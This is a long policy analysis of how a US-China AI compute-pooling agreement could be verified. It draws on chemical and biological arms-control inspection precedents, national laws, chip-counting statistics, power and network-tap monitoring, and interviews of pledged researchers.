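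Most of these are routine inspections of plants that a state has declared. The convention also lets one member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.

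Few governments would have accepted this without managed access, inspection rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to the question being checked. The host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present, so that the test does not reveal a product's recipe. In a building with many rooms, it can let inspectors choose some at random instead of opening every one. When the host holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

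These methods would transfer well to a data centre. An inspector can read a chip's serial number without seeing what is on any screen, and a lab has little reason to object if she picks 50 racks at random. The methods would work less well for models, because the file that proves what a lab has built is also its most valuable secret. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would therefore often have to judge what a system can do, whereas a chemical inspector can check whether a substance is present.

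The United States ratified the convention in 1997, but Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998, and inspectors did not enter American commercial plants until 2000. The delay arose because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. Any pledge of private labs would face the same problem.

Under the implementing law, officials must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner can refuse without giving a reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can get an administrative warrant by showing a judge that it chose the plant on neutral grounds. A challenge inspection, which is prompted by suspicion of cheating, requires a criminal search warrant, which is harder to get because the government must show probable cause. A foreign government may have good intelligence that a plant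 is cheating but be unwilling to show it to an American judge.

Congress also let the president deny any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. Arms-control specialists warned that other countries would claim the same right. The law also bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A more useful provision lets companies seek compensation from the US government if an inspector's actions cause them to lose trade secrets, and AI labs would probably ask for at least that protection.

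No state has requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not invoke such rights against a violator backed by a great power, and propose that anomalies in monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically. States may also stay quiet to protect intelligence sources or avoid a retaliatory request. In a pool led by the United States and China, every serious accusation would be against a great power or one of its friends, so an automatic trigger would be very useful.

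### The exchange of visits to biological laboratories

In the 1990s Britain, the United States and Russia inspected one another's biological facilities, including private ones. This arrangement is the closest precedent for rivals checking each other's labs on equal terms, but it collapsed within a few years.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the work. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites.

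The Soviet state could order these laboratories to admit inspectors, and it could also prepare them for the visits. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, later described how his staff removed incriminating equipment and planned long meals and speeches to use up the visitors' time. The inspectors still found chambers suited to testing germs as aerosols at Obolensk, south of Moscow. At the Vector institute in Siberia, an employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the institute was working on smallpox. The employee's superiors then denied it.

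Alibek was among the Soviet officials who visited four American sites that December, including the former weapons centre at Fort Detrick. He saw no sign of an active weapons programme and defected to the United States the following year.

After Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992, the Russian, British and US governments issued a joint statement in September setting out further visits. Teams could go to any non-military biological site at any time to clear up ambiguities. They would have unrestricted access and could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, subject to protection for commercial secrets. Western teams would visit Russian sites first, Russian teams would then make comparable visits in Britain and the United States, and visits to military sites would come later.

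In October 1993 and January 1994, British and American inspectors went to Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. At Pokrov, officially a centre for veterinary vaccines, they saw hardened bunkers and equipment for growing viruses in very large numbers of eggs. They thought these made far more sense for weapons than for animal health. Their hosts disagreed, and the joint statement had no procedure for settling the dispute.

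A Russian team made the return visits in February and March 1994, going to Pfizer facilities in the United States and a plant near Liverpool run by the vaccine maker Evans Medical. One of the Pfizer sites was in Indiana, where the US government had built a factory during the Second World War to fill bombs with anthrax, so the Russians had a plausible reason for choosing it. But the joint statement bound only governments, so Pfizer's cooperation was voluntary. A company gains little by letting a foreign state search its fermentation halls, especially when the visitors could take ordinary equipment for a weapons plant. The American drug industry later lobbied against routine visits under a proposed protocol to the convention, and Washington rejected the protocol in 2001.

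The visits stopped when the three governments turned to the military sites. The Russian defence ministry would not open its laboratories, and negotiators spent the mid-1990s arguing over what reciprocal access should mean before the talks lapsed. Western inspectors have never entered the main military facilities at Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg.

The process failed despite equal treatment, which may have made it easier to obstruct. Each Western demand entitled Russia to make one of its own, and disputes over American drug plants took up time that inspectors could have spent on the laboratories that mattered most. The order of visits also favoured Russia, which had more to hide and could complete the civilian stage, take credit for it and stop. A pooling agreement that left military AI laboratories for a second phase would risk the same outcome.

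### What Chinese law would allow

An order from Beijing would not by itself protect a Chinese engineer who answered a foreign inspector's questions. The Data Security Law and the Counter-Espionage Law would still restrict what the engineer could hand over. A 2024 revision of the state-secrets law also required government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. Officials decide what these laws cover, sometimes after the information has been shared. An engineer who explained a training log could learn months later that it was secret, so it would be safer to say as little as possible.

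China has changed such rules before to let foreigners in. Its securities regulator used to require Chinese agencies to lead any on-site inspection of the audit papers of companies listed abroad. It dropped that requirement in revised rules that took effect in March 2023, after the agreement with the PCAOB. A pooling agreement would need similar amendments to several laws at once, and the security ministries would be harder to persuade than a securities regulator.

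Chinese authorities have been strengthening their own powers to inspect. Rules in force since 1 October 2026 let police enter network operators' premises with at least two officers and a written notice, according to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026). Police may bring in outside technicians, but must vet and direct them. A foreign inspector admitted as one of these technicians would therefore take direction from the state she was supposed to check.

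Other new rules may leave useful records. Since 20 August 2026, companies that process what China classes as important data have had to assess their security risks every year, file the report with the authorities and keep it for at least three years. National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) notes that official commentary gives training AI models as an example of a change that might call for an extra assessment. Regulators share the reports with the state-security authorities and can spot-check them. A Verifier could compare past reports with the baseline declaration, since a company that wrote its reports before any pledge existed had no reason to make them match. But she would have to ask the Chinese state for them, because the rules give foreign bodies no right to see them.

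### What European and American law would allow

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

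No other Western regulator has powers comparable to the European Commission's, which cover American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. But these powers are less useful to a partner checking a pledge. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military or national-security purposes, or to research on models before their release, so the Commission could examine the model a lab sells but not a better, unreleased one. Its officials must also keep companies' secrets confidential, and could not simply pass their findings to Beijing or Washington.

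American states mostly require reports. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, an unusual requirement that could alert a Verifier to systems the public has never seen. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill that would have required yearly independent audits. Even those audits would have tested whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether its government has kept a promise to another country.

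Krawec (2026) reaches a similar view of voluntary disclosure in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, which compares 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency with possible equivalents for AI. She rated voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible, because they depend on each firm's consent. A pooling agreement would most need a full inventory of a data centre's hardware, but she rated its feasibility low for now because no international body can compel firms to submit one.

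American labs have begun to offer more access than the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Amodei had urged every lab to do, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who are in a lab every day can notice projects that visitors aren't told about, and can ask why half a team has stopped coming to meetings. But both promises are voluntary, and no American law determines who chooses the evaluators or who they may share their findings with. Beijing is also unlikely to trust reports on Anthropic from an evaluator whom Anthropic trusts with its training runs.

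Rival states have stationed inspectors at each other's factories before. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Utah plant belonged to Hercules, a private company that made rocket motors for the US government and could hardly refuse its main customer, whereas the leading AI labs have millions of other customers. The inspectors at both plants also measured large objects at the gate, while an evaluator who sits among a lab's researchers sees far more and could remember much of it after leaving.

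### Access clauses for a pooling agreement

Some clauses would have to differ from one legal system to another.

| Problem | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | A published law that exempts the inspections from secrecy, data, espionage and police-inspection rules | An act of Congress that provides for warrants, and signed consent from each lab before the pledge takes effect | A treaty power to inspect sites, because the AI Act covers models on the market |
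| Interviews | Written immunity for staff, and no official in the room | A waiver of the lab's confidentiality agreements; staff may still decline | The same waiver, within national employment law |
| Secrets shown to foreigners | Advance clearance for listed types of record | Export licences for the inspectors | Permission for the Commission to share findings with the project |
| Likely cause of lost access | An order from Beijing during an unrelated dispute | A lab's withdrawal, a court ruling or a presidential veto | A national government's claim that a site concerns its security |

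The export licences matter because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. Without a licence, a lab that opened its files to a Chinese inspector could be breaking the law.

Getting labs to consent to inspections in advance would avoid most disputes over warrants, though probably not all. Each lab could consent by contract as a condition of receiving the project's money and chips, and the contract should bind whoever buys the lab later. A lab could still break the contract and argue about damages afterwards, so Congress would need to provide for warrants as well. The agreement should let the project's own monitoring records count as grounds for a challenge inspection, so that a partner would not have to present its intelligence to an American court.

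Other clauses should be the same everywhere. They should follow the PCAOB's conditions, under which the Verifier alone would choose the sites, files and people, and could add to the list after arriving. Notice should be short, perhaps two days for a data centre, since a lab can move files much faster than Biopreparat could move fermenters. The host would keep the right to managed access, with a list of what it may cover up. If it covers anything else, or offers no other way to answer the inspectors' question, they should record a refusal.

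The agreement also has to say who the inspectors are. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification arrangements under bilateral treaties. Standing institutions ran only about a fifth of all arrangements in the same data, but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge procedures. Thirteen is a small number, and the figures mainly describe what treaties provide for rather than how well those provisions worked. They still suggest a reasonable division of labour, with Chinese and American inspectors making the routine visits and a joint body handling accusations. Recruiting staff for that body would be difficult, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior AI engineer's at $500,000 to $3 million.

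The penalty for refusing inspectors access should be automatic, so that no official has to find the courage to impose it. If inspectors record a refusal and the host state does not correct it within, say, ten days, the state should lose access to new joint models until it does. The rule should apply whether Beijing gave an order, a lab locked its doors or a president invoked national security, because the partner is equally unable to inspect the lab in each case. American negotiators would object, fairly, that their government could lose its rights through the conduct of a company it does not control. But exempting refusals by private companies would let a government benefit from one it had quietly encouraged.

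Both governments would insist on keeping some military sites completely closed to inspectors, and an agreement that required access to every site would probably fail, as the biological visits did. The agreement could instead require each state to list its closed sites from the first day, limit the number of chips they hold, and let its partner read meters on their power supply. Any site not on the list would be open to inspection.

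## Checking pledged compute

Inspectors at a declared data centre have to check whether its equipment cabinets, called racks, hold the chips listed in the baseline declaration. Existing methods are good enough for much of this work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of compute among what states can verify today or in the near future. The *Summary* of verification research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests that inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, much as American and Russian inspectors checked each other's missiles under the START treaties. It is much harder to show that the chips are used only for the joint project.

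Suppose that a state had pledged Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to a joint project. Outsiders know that in March 2025 it held about 200,000 chips, which needed about 300 megawatts of power. Its early racks held 64 chips each. If all its racks did, the site had about 3,125 racks.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors can start checking the chips before they travel. The state gives them each chip's serial number and location in the building, and they compare the serial numbers with purchase orders, delivery notes and the supplier's sales records. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, so several companies can have records of the same chip, and a forger would have to alter all of them. The records are weaker evidence when the chip's maker, its buyer and their auditors all answer to the same party-state.

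*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. It acknowledges that this would be difficult for chips already in use, because inspectors would have to reconstruct who had owned them and where they had been.

At the site, a small team could count 3,125 racks in a day or two, but some of the racks might be empty. The inspectors therefore open a random sample. If a share *f* of the racks is missing its chips, the probability that *n* random checks find at least one gap is about

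1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

This is because each check misses the gap with probability 1 − *f*, and the gap stays hidden only if every check misses it. If 5 per cent of the racks are empty, 59 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The table gives the equivalent numbers for other gaps at a site like Colossus.

| Share of racks that are empty | Chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
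|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 59 |
| 2% | 4,000 | 149 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 299 |

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) points out that the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. Fifty-nine checks work about as well for 30,000 racks as for 3,000. But 5 per cent of the larger site would be 100,000 chips, so the partners should set their target as a number of missing chips rather than a percentage. Even a small gap could matter, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, about 1 per cent of the number at Colossus. Frontier labs now use far more, however.

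The formula works only if the inspectors choose racks at random and recognise every gap they encounter. A host could fill a rack with old chips in new casings. If an inspector spotted these fakes only half the time, she would need 119 checks instead of 59. Technicians should therefore remove a few chips, read their built-in identifiers and compare their speed on a standard calculation with that of a chip of known origin. The host could also move chips between halls ahead of the inspectors, or truck them to the next site on the list. To prevent this, the inspectors can seal the doors between halls, stop all deliveries during the visit and send teams to several sites on the same day.

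### Power and a test run

Inspectors can use a power meter to check their chip count independently. If Colossus needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, each chip accounted for 1,500 watts. Most of its chips were Nvidia H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each. A complete server with eight H100s also contains ordinary processors, fans and network cards, and Nvidia rates it at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. If cooling and electrical losses added another 18 per cent, the total would be about 1,500 watts per chip, so the declared power is consistent with the declared number of chips.

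An ordinary day's reading is harder to interpret. If the meter showed 240 megawatts, 40,000 chips might be missing, or all 200,000 might be running at four-fifths of full power. To find out, the inspectors can ask the operators to run an agreed calculation on every chip at once. If all the chips are there, the power should rise close to 300 megawatts and the calculation should finish on time. A state could use electric heaters to replace the power draw of missing chips, but the heaters would not help finish the calculation.

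The inspectors should supply fresh random numbers for the test so that nobody can work out the answers in advance. They should also restrict the building's outside connections so that another data centre can't do the work. The test should include a training job across the whole cluster to check the connections between the chips.

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, also describes a memory test. Inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data that can't be compressed, then ask for pieces of it back at short notice. A machine with less memory than its owner declared can't hold all the data, and a full memory has no room for a hidden program. It would take tens of minutes to fill the working memory of a group of servers and hours to fill their storage drives. Engineers have only begun to experiment with this method on AI hardware.

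All of these measurements have some error. If the estimate of 1,500 watts per chip were 5 per cent too high or too low, inspectors could not detect a gap of 10,000 chips from the meter readings. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters could measure a whole data centre, while precise readings for each chip might require changes to the servers. Meters on each rack or server are a reasonable compromise. Inspectors would also have to look for unmetered cables and backup generators.

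### Keeping the capacity available

A state could pass the inspection and remove the chips a week later. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors install cameras to make sure declared chips stay in their data centres. Most data centres already have security cameras, so this would not be very intrusive. Inspectors could put the cameras in cases that reveal tampering and review the recordings on site, as international nuclear inspectors do, so that no footage has to leave the building.

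Remote checks are cheaper but easier to fool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares several that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. An auditor can direct a video tour of a site, for example, but the host could stage the tour or generate false footage with AI. Another method measures how quickly a chip replies to messages from servers at known locations. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 100 kilometres from the server. The host can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

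Checking reply times depends on a secret key inside the chip, which proves that the reply came from that chip. MIRI warns that a well-funded state could extract the key from a current chip and let another computer answer in its place. Avellar suggests using reply times as a first check, followed by a video tour or a visit if something looks wrong. This seems sensible, since a state might defeat the reply-time check.

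Large losses of capacity would show up in the project's logs, but small ones are harder to judge because chips often fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faulty chips or faulty chip memory caused about half of them. A state could report working chips as broken and send them to a national lab. The agreement should therefore require operators to keep every failed chip until an inspector has tested it and crossed its serial number off the list.

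### Whether the chips do only the project's work

Inspectors would find a full rack and a steady power reading even if the host ran a rival's training job at night. Most research on verification assumes that the state being checked operates the machines alone. A joint project can improve on that arrangement by having engineers from both sides control the scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run on which chips. The host would then have to hide any diversion from people who use the cluster every day. The host would still own the building and employ the technicians who maintain the machines, so its partner would want evidence that does not depend on the scheduler.

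Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which inspectors compare the chip time available with the time that the declared work should have taken. One version uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = operations in the declared work ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. If all 200,000 chips ran for a 30-day month, they would provide 144 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the project can show 2 × 10^26 operations and utilisation was 40 per cent, the work accounts for 139 million chip-hours and leaves 5 million unexplained. But if the host had secretly raised utilisation to 45 per cent, the same work would have taken only 123 million chip-hours. The remaining 21 million would be enough to run about 28,500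 chips for the month.

Inspectors can guard against this by assuming high utilisation, but they would then suspect honest operators whose software was inefficient. Joint engineers could estimate actual utilisation better because they would have written and run the jobs. Even so, this kind of accounting detects large diversions better than small ones.

Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of hardware that could give inspectors more direct evidence.

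**On-chip features.** Some AI chips can block unapproved system software at startup, and can isolate a program so that even the chip's owner cannot read or alter it. With further development, a chip could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data it used. This would give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips do, but it relies on security that researchers have often broken. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that protected environments on AI chips need more research before governments could rely on them to verify a treaty.

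**Network taps** copy data as it passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world to calculate hashes of the traffic. The Verifier receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the data. The Verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the host must put the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. These computers repeat the declared calculation and report whether the result matches.

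Analog sensors for power, temperature or electromagnetic signals can show whether a chip's activity fits the declared job. They do not expose the model to the inspectors, and technicians could add them to existing machines. But measurement error could hide a small undeclared job, and a skilled host might design an undeclared job that produces readings similar to those of the declared one.

Taps seem the most promising for a joint project, partly because neither side has to trust the other's chips. In Cankaya's system, glass splitters send identical copies of the light in a cable to each side's devices. The host can recompute the hashes to check that the Verifier's tap sends out nothing else. At least three groups of computers, one trusted by each partner and one by a third party, then repeat the sampled work, and no result leaves the room unless all the groups get the same one. Inspectors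 from both sides only need to examine simple parts such as the splitters.

This works only if the repeated calculation produces exactly the same answer. But AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their work, so a host could blame rounding for a mismatch or hide messages in the variations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses this problem for inference. According to Cankaya, auditors can reproduce the original rounding, even on different hardware, if the host records details such as the software version and the number of requests that the chips processed together.

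Taps also make a secret job less useful by restricting how its results can leave the building. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a system that tests how well permitted calculations predict the cluster's output. The better the prediction, the less room there is for hidden messages. Cankaya considers it realistic to reduce secret channels, such as radio signals or pulses on a power line, to below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a host would need about 500 years to send out a two-terabyte model, but it could still send about 11 megabytes a day. That is more than a million words of text, enough for the answers to many questions. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying drives through the door.

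Taps at the edge of the site should be cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts their upfront cost at less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Tapping the faster cables inside the site is much harder, but inspectors might have to do it if the protected area is smaller than the cluster used for a training run.

A simpler restriction would suit the chips that each partner keeps to run its own copy of the joint model. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can send and receive text but cannot exchange the much larger amounts of data that an efficient training run needs. This would make it difficult for a state to turn these chips into a rival training cluster, but it would not make the model harder to misuse.

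### How far the hardware had come by late 2026

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of frontier development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published soon afterwards, describes two pilot projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a system of network taps and repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controlled the plan for attacking Lucid's monitoring equipment and was to publish the results, including failures.

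Both projects are valuable because earlier work was mostly theoretical, but they were very small compared with a site of 3,125 racks. Amodo also has an interest in persuading governments to pay for this work, and its account includes no test results from either pilot. Lucid's arrangement should produce more convincing evidence, since people outside the company choose the attacks.

MIRI published Cankaya's system paper on 23 June 2026 as a working draft, and he asks experts to find its mistakes. He believes engineers could build most of the system from parts already on sale, but nobody had yet made one important component, a filter with fixed circuits that removes hidden messages from network traffic. He also leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power them and how the partners should investigate a mismatch that might be an ordinary fault.

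Harack and colleagues outline a scheme that would need special-purpose hardware in the monitored data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides could verify. Two pilots fall far short of that. If states signed a pooling agreement now, inspectors could count chips from the first month. For some years, though, the partners would have to rely mainly on power meters, audits of the project's own records and joint control of the scheduler to show that the chips served nobody else.

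### Rented compute

When a lab rents its compute, the owners also have to agree to the pledge. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the buildings and Oracle provides the computing equipment. If the United States pledged OpenAI's compute there, Crusoe and Oracle would both have to let inspectors in, and Oracle would have to accept the project as a user. A Chinese lab that rents chips in Malaysia would need the consent of the chips' owner and the Malaysian government, neither of which China controls. The United States could also end the lease through export rules like those it announced in November.

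A pledge of rented compute should include the lease, signed consent from the machines' owner and permission from the country where the machines are located. The lease must last as long as the pledge. It should also reserve particular machines, because otherwise the cloud company could use any suitable server and inspectors would have no fixed set of chips to count. Inspectors can compare the cloud company's bills, which usually charge by the chip-hour, with the meter readings and the project's own logs. Different organisations hold these three records, which should agree.

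Rented chips can also be counted twice. China might list chips that a Chinese lab rents abroad, while the United States lists them as the property of an American cloud company. The partners should compare serial numbers across their declarations before either pledge takes effect, and credit each chip only once.

If someone diverts rented chips, the inspectors have to decide whether the cloud company or its customer was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report becomes evidence of complicity. Cloud companies could also vet their customers more closely. Avellar recommends searching company filings for hidden owners and comparing a customer's declared use with its known business. These checks are useful before a sale or lease, but they would not catch an honest customer that later changed its plans.

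For short leases, it would be simpler for the state to contribute the money and let the project rent the chips itself. The project would then have its own contract with the cloud company, and nobody would have to check whether the lab had passed on the chips.

### Chips from a distrusted supplier

The American and Chinese governments distrust each other's leading chipmakers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building secret access into its chips. The United States has long treated Huawei as a security threat, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. American engineers might need special permission to work on the part of a joint cluster that uses Ascend chips.

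A partner may suspect that the supplier has misreported a chip's speed. If the chip is slower than declared, the test run should show it. A chip faster than declared is a bigger problem because it can finish the project's work and have time left for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the suspect chip with known chips, or taking samples apart and scanning their circuits.

No scan can prove that a chip is free of hidden functions. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. The change was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He concludes that rivals should stop trying to build complex chips that both trust.

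Inspectors can instead use a chip they distrust, provided they withhold the host's declared result from it. A small, simple device that the Verifier trusts sends the chip the inputs of a calculation and compares the chip's output with the declared result. A sabotaged chip could copy the declared result if it had access to it, but otherwise it has to do the calculation. The host could also translate its code so that the Verifier can repeat some of the work on its own brand of chip.

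A distrusted chip might still leak the project's secrets. Taps at the edge of the site would also help with this, since stolen information has to leave the building, and a few hundred cables are easier to watch than the billions of transistors in each chip.

### What outsiders can already see

American data centres appear in many public records. Developers apply for building and air-quality permits, utilities file plans with state regulators, and listed companies report their spending and major leases. Researchers at groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, combine these records with satellite images to estimate a site's power from features such as its cooling equipment. Local campaigners can be just as useful to a Verifier. In April 2025 an environmental group published aerial photographs showing 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus, although the company had applied for permits for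 only 15.

American records have gaps as well. Developers often buy land through obscure subsidiaries and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Companies rarely publish an exact list of their chips, and inferring the number from a site's power is risky because an outsider who guessed the wrong chip generation would be off by tens of thousands. At about 2 kilowatts for each newer chip and its share of cooling, a 300-megawatt site could run about 150,000 chips, compared with 200,000 at Colossus in March 2025.

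More information is public in China than many people expect. Local governments release some environmental and investment approvals, state bodies advertise tenders, and listed companies report their capital spending. In July 2025, Bloomberg used such documents to identify plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at data centres in western China. The documents recorded what developers wanted to install but did not show that they had obtained the chips. Foreign researchers have lost access to some Chinese company databases since 2023, and officials can remove a sensitive document once outsiders start quoting it.

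Satellites are the least affected by these differences because they photograph both countries. They can show a new building, its electrical substation and its cooling units, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. They cannot show whose chips are inside or which lab uses them. An analyst can often learn this in the United States by looking up the permit or the lease, but in China she is more likely to need an inspector.

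The same number of visits to each country would therefore leave the American side less certain than the Chinese side. It would be better to agree on the largest gap that may go undetected in either country, such as 2,000 chips, and let inspectors make as many visits as they need to rule out a larger one. China would probably receive more visits under this rule, but it could reduce the number by publishing the permits, power contracts and equipment records for its pledged sites.

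## Checking pledged staff

Suppose a state has pledged 60 senior researchers by name, as the democracy did in the specimen declaration. Its partner has to check that these people exist, did the work credited to them, and have moved to the project. It also has to judge whether they can speak freely and whether they will stay. Records and tests can largely establish who the researchers are and what they have done. Their freedom to speak and willingness to stay depend on threats, loyalties and job offers that an inspector mostly can't see.

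### Identity and past work

The Verifier can start with payroll, tax and social-insurance records from before the talks became public. These should show when each person joined the lab and, from their pay, roughly how senior they were. The Chinese state keeps the tax and social-insurance records, so it could invent an employee. Conference programmes, university theses and dated contributions to public software are harder to forge because copies exist abroad. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model lists contributors by role and marks those who had already left the company. The Verifier could compare that list with the names in the declaration and ask about any differences.

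Author lists are better evidence that someone worked at a lab than that their work was important. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, of whom the company called 85 "core", and 1,254 contributors to Google DeepMind's Gemini, of whom 712 were core. The labs define "contributor" and "core" differently. A listed contributor could have designed the training run or fixed a minor fault in it.

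Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether a person has the knowledge her role requires, and whether the declared number of people in that role is normal. The first check calls for a technical interview. A researcher who ran pre-training should be able to explain why her team restarted a run, which experiments it abandoned and who argued against the final design. An impostor could memorise the team's published paper, but would struggle with follow-up questions about failures the paper leaves out. Inspectors can interview two members of the same team separately and compare their answers with the training logs. They should keep phones and earpieces out of the room, since an AI model could give an impostor plausible answers.

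The inspectors should interview all 60 named researchers but only need a random sample of the other staff. As with empty racks, 59 random checks would very probably include at least one impostor if one in 20 people on a large payroll were fake. The interviewer needs to be an expert to recognise an impostor, and most such experts work for competing labs.

Competing labs would normally refuse to let each other's experts ask these questions. The objection is weaker in a joint project, because the researchers are there to share what they know with their new colleagues, but it still applies to work outside the pledge. A researcher who once advised the armed forces might reveal something about that work while answering a harmless question, so the partners would have to agree on the topics beforehand.

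Baker and colleagues also describe a way for employees to check their employer's claims without showing them to the Verifier. The lab loads its declaration onto a computer, and an employee reads the parts about her own work while representatives of both sides sit where they can't see the screen. The Verifier receives only a hash, to confirm that the text matches what the lab has declared elsewhere. The employee can then say whether the text is accurate. This would be a good way to find out whether a declaration about pledged staff credits one person with another's work.

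### Joint work and continued presence

A mediocre engineer may interview well, so the partners should also watch the pledged researchers work. They could put people from both labs into mixed teams for a few weeks and give them a problem none of them has seen. For example, the Verifier could plant ten faults in the code for a small training run and record how many each team finds and how long it takes. Researchers of known ability should take the same test to provide a baseline.

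The test is better at exposing weak researchers than at proving that the state has sent its best. A strong researcher could also hold back, either on orders or because she resents being sent. Mixed teams make holding back harder, since colleagues who share a task for weeks can often tell when someone is withholding an idea.

Continued presence is better evidence than any single test. A person who turns up most days for six months, takes part in design arguments and repairs other people's code is very probably the engineer she claims to be. The project can keep its own attendance and code records, which the contributing state can't easily alter. These records would also show whether a researcher has moved. If she spends one week in three at her old lab, the project gets at most two-thirds of her time.

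### Whether researchers can speak freely

Scher and Thiergart think interviews are likely to be effective and note that they have strong precedent. Harack and colleagues accept that interviews can give a Verifier fairly high confidence when the stakes are low, but argue that a state with a lot to lose would go to extraordinary lengths to defeat them. It could make sure that anyone who had seen a violation was unavailable or loyal. It could also use loyalty tests and threats, including threats to relatives, while showing the Verifier a complete and accurate account of its official rules. An agreement can oblige employees to tell the truth, but the Verifier cannot prove that nobody has threatened them.

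Secrecy makes checking staff harder. Harack and colleagues expect that states would not agree to a thorough interview scheme on a matter central to their security, because interviewees could let slip far more than the Verifier needed to know. Even a list of where key people live and work might help a foreign intelligence service.

The UN inspections in Iraq faced both problems. In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. In March 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted its terms. He added that it was difficult to rule out undue influence on interviews held inside Iraq. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the reluctance of the other 28 had been poor evidence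 that Iraq was hiding any.

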